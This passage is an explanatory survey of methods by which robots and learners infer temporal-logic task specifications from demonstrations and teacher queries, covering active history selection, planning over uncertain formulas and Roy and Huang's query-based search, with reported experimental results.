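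The patrol task was harder because histories multiply quickly. At depth nine, 414 million pairs of histories had to lead to different memory states, and storing them took about 25 gigabytes. The researchers therefore let the program choose which longer histories to examine:

1. Find the labelled machines that fit all histories up to a short depth. At depth six, there were 1,152.
2. Draw a sample of these candidates, and generate pairs of slightly longer histories that end on the same tile.
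3. Prefer the pairs on which the candidates are most evenly split, with half putting the machine in the same memory state after both histories and half in different ones.
4. Look up how the demonstrator acts after the best 250 pairs. If it acts differently after the two histories of a pair, discard every candidate that puts the machine in the same state.
5. Increase the depth by one and repeat.

With samples of 200 candidates, 96.6% of 30 runs had narrowed the list to the true answer by depth 13. Runs that chose pairs at random still had 378 candidates on average. The selective method needed 0.15 gigabytes for its pairs and took about half as long as the exhaustive one. Like the earlier method, it assumes that the demonstrator's action probabilities are known exactly.

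### Acting on several formulas at once

A robot may have to act before anyone has settled which formula is right. Shah and colleagues describe *planning with uncertain specifications*, in which the robot plans for its whole posterior over formulas instead of only the most probable one. Suppose a robot laying a table assigns probability 0.7 to a formula that requires it to place the bowl and never the fork, and 0.3 to one that also requires it to place the plate before the bowl. Under their minimum regret criterion, the robot's score rises by each formula's probability if the robot satisfies that formula and falls by the same amount if it doesn't.

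| What the robot places | Score | Probability that the result is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 | 100% |
| Bowl only | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 70% |
| Fork | −0.3 − 0.7 = −1 | 0% |

The program tracks what remains to be done under each formula, adds this to the world state, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the policy with the best score. Here the robot places the plate and then the bowl, which is safe but limits its options unnecessarily if the plate doesn't matter.

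A teacher can remove the doubt by accepting or rejecting the robot's own attempt at the task. The robot chooses the attempt whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%, which in this example means placing only the bowl. Acceptance makes the shorter formula far more probable, and rejection favours the longer one. Because the teacher judges the trace rather than the demonstrator's skill, this also helps when demonstrators are clumsy. In the earlier example, the learner would find out whether red matters if a reliable teacher judged one trace that touches red and reaches yellow.

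In simulations that began with two demonstrations, asking up to six questions led to formulas closer to the truth than adding the same number of demonstrations did. Learning only from demonstrations made the posterior just as narrow, but often around the wrong formula. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations make the learner confident in rules that nobody intended.

In another test of the method, 27 people each gave two demonstrations and answered three questions. Afterwards, every robot laid the table correctly in all three of its test runs. The true formula was the most probable one for 14 of the 21 people who taught a fixed arrangement, but for only two of the six who taught a task with optional cutlery. A robot that plans for many formulas at once can therefore behave correctly while still being wrong about the task.

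### Questions that separate two formulas

Roy and Huang's method needs no demonstrations, only a teacher who labels traces as acceptable or not. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels so far, takes the smallest as its hypothesis, and compares it with the others one at a time. For each comparison, it looks for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other, and the teacher labels that trace. If the hypothesis were "charge and avoid lava" and the rival added the drying rule, a suitable trace would be "blue, yellow". *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* has to guess the label of such a trace from the agent's detour.

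Each answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas being compared. If no trace satisfies one formula and violates the other, the two are equivalent, and the learner discards the rival without asking a question. If the list contains the true formula and the learner compares every rival, it ends with a formula equivalent to the true one. In the worst case, the learner asks one fewer question than there are non-equivalent formulas in the list, but most answers eliminate many formulas at once.

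With a simulated teacher, the learner identified all 36 target formulas in every run. Starting from ten labelled traces, it needed 6.2 more queries on average when it could query any trace, and 2.5 when it could query only traces possible in a simulated environment. The longest formulas, of size seven, took about 21 labels in total to identify from lists of up to 5.1 million candidates.

The second setting, which limits the learner to traces possible in the environment, needs fewer questions because it leaves more undetermined. The learner found about 310 rival formulas per run that no possible trace could separate from its hypothesis, compared with 14 when it could invent traces. Invented traces can help when the map has no lava, because a teacher can still reject a trace that crosses it.

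The learner can return the wrong formula if it stops early. When it stopped after comparing three rivals, it found the right formula in 92 of 100 runs with invented traces, but in only 40 of 80 runs in the environments. Across all the versions that compared only three rivals, testing each run with 60 random traces exposed 3 of the 135 wrong answers in the environments.

The teacher can also give hints, such as that something required is missing. When the learner used correct hints to narrow its list of candidate formulas, it asked for up to 16% fewer labels. Wrong hints used this way cut its success to 74 of 100 runs with invented traces and 43 of 80 in the environments. Wrong hints did no lasting harm when the learner used hints only to decide which candidates to compare first.

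Some query-based methods don't need a person to answer the queries. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a reinforcement-learning agent answers a query by trying a sequence of events and recording the reward. This works when the environment provides the reward, but an observer trying to infer someone else's task doesn't have that source of answers.

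Roy and Huang haven't yet tested their method with human teachers or with wrong labels. The method also needs a limit on the formula's size. Raising that limit to nine produced 31.4 million formulas, and one run took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The gridworld's drying rule alone has size nine by their measure, and the whole task has size 15.
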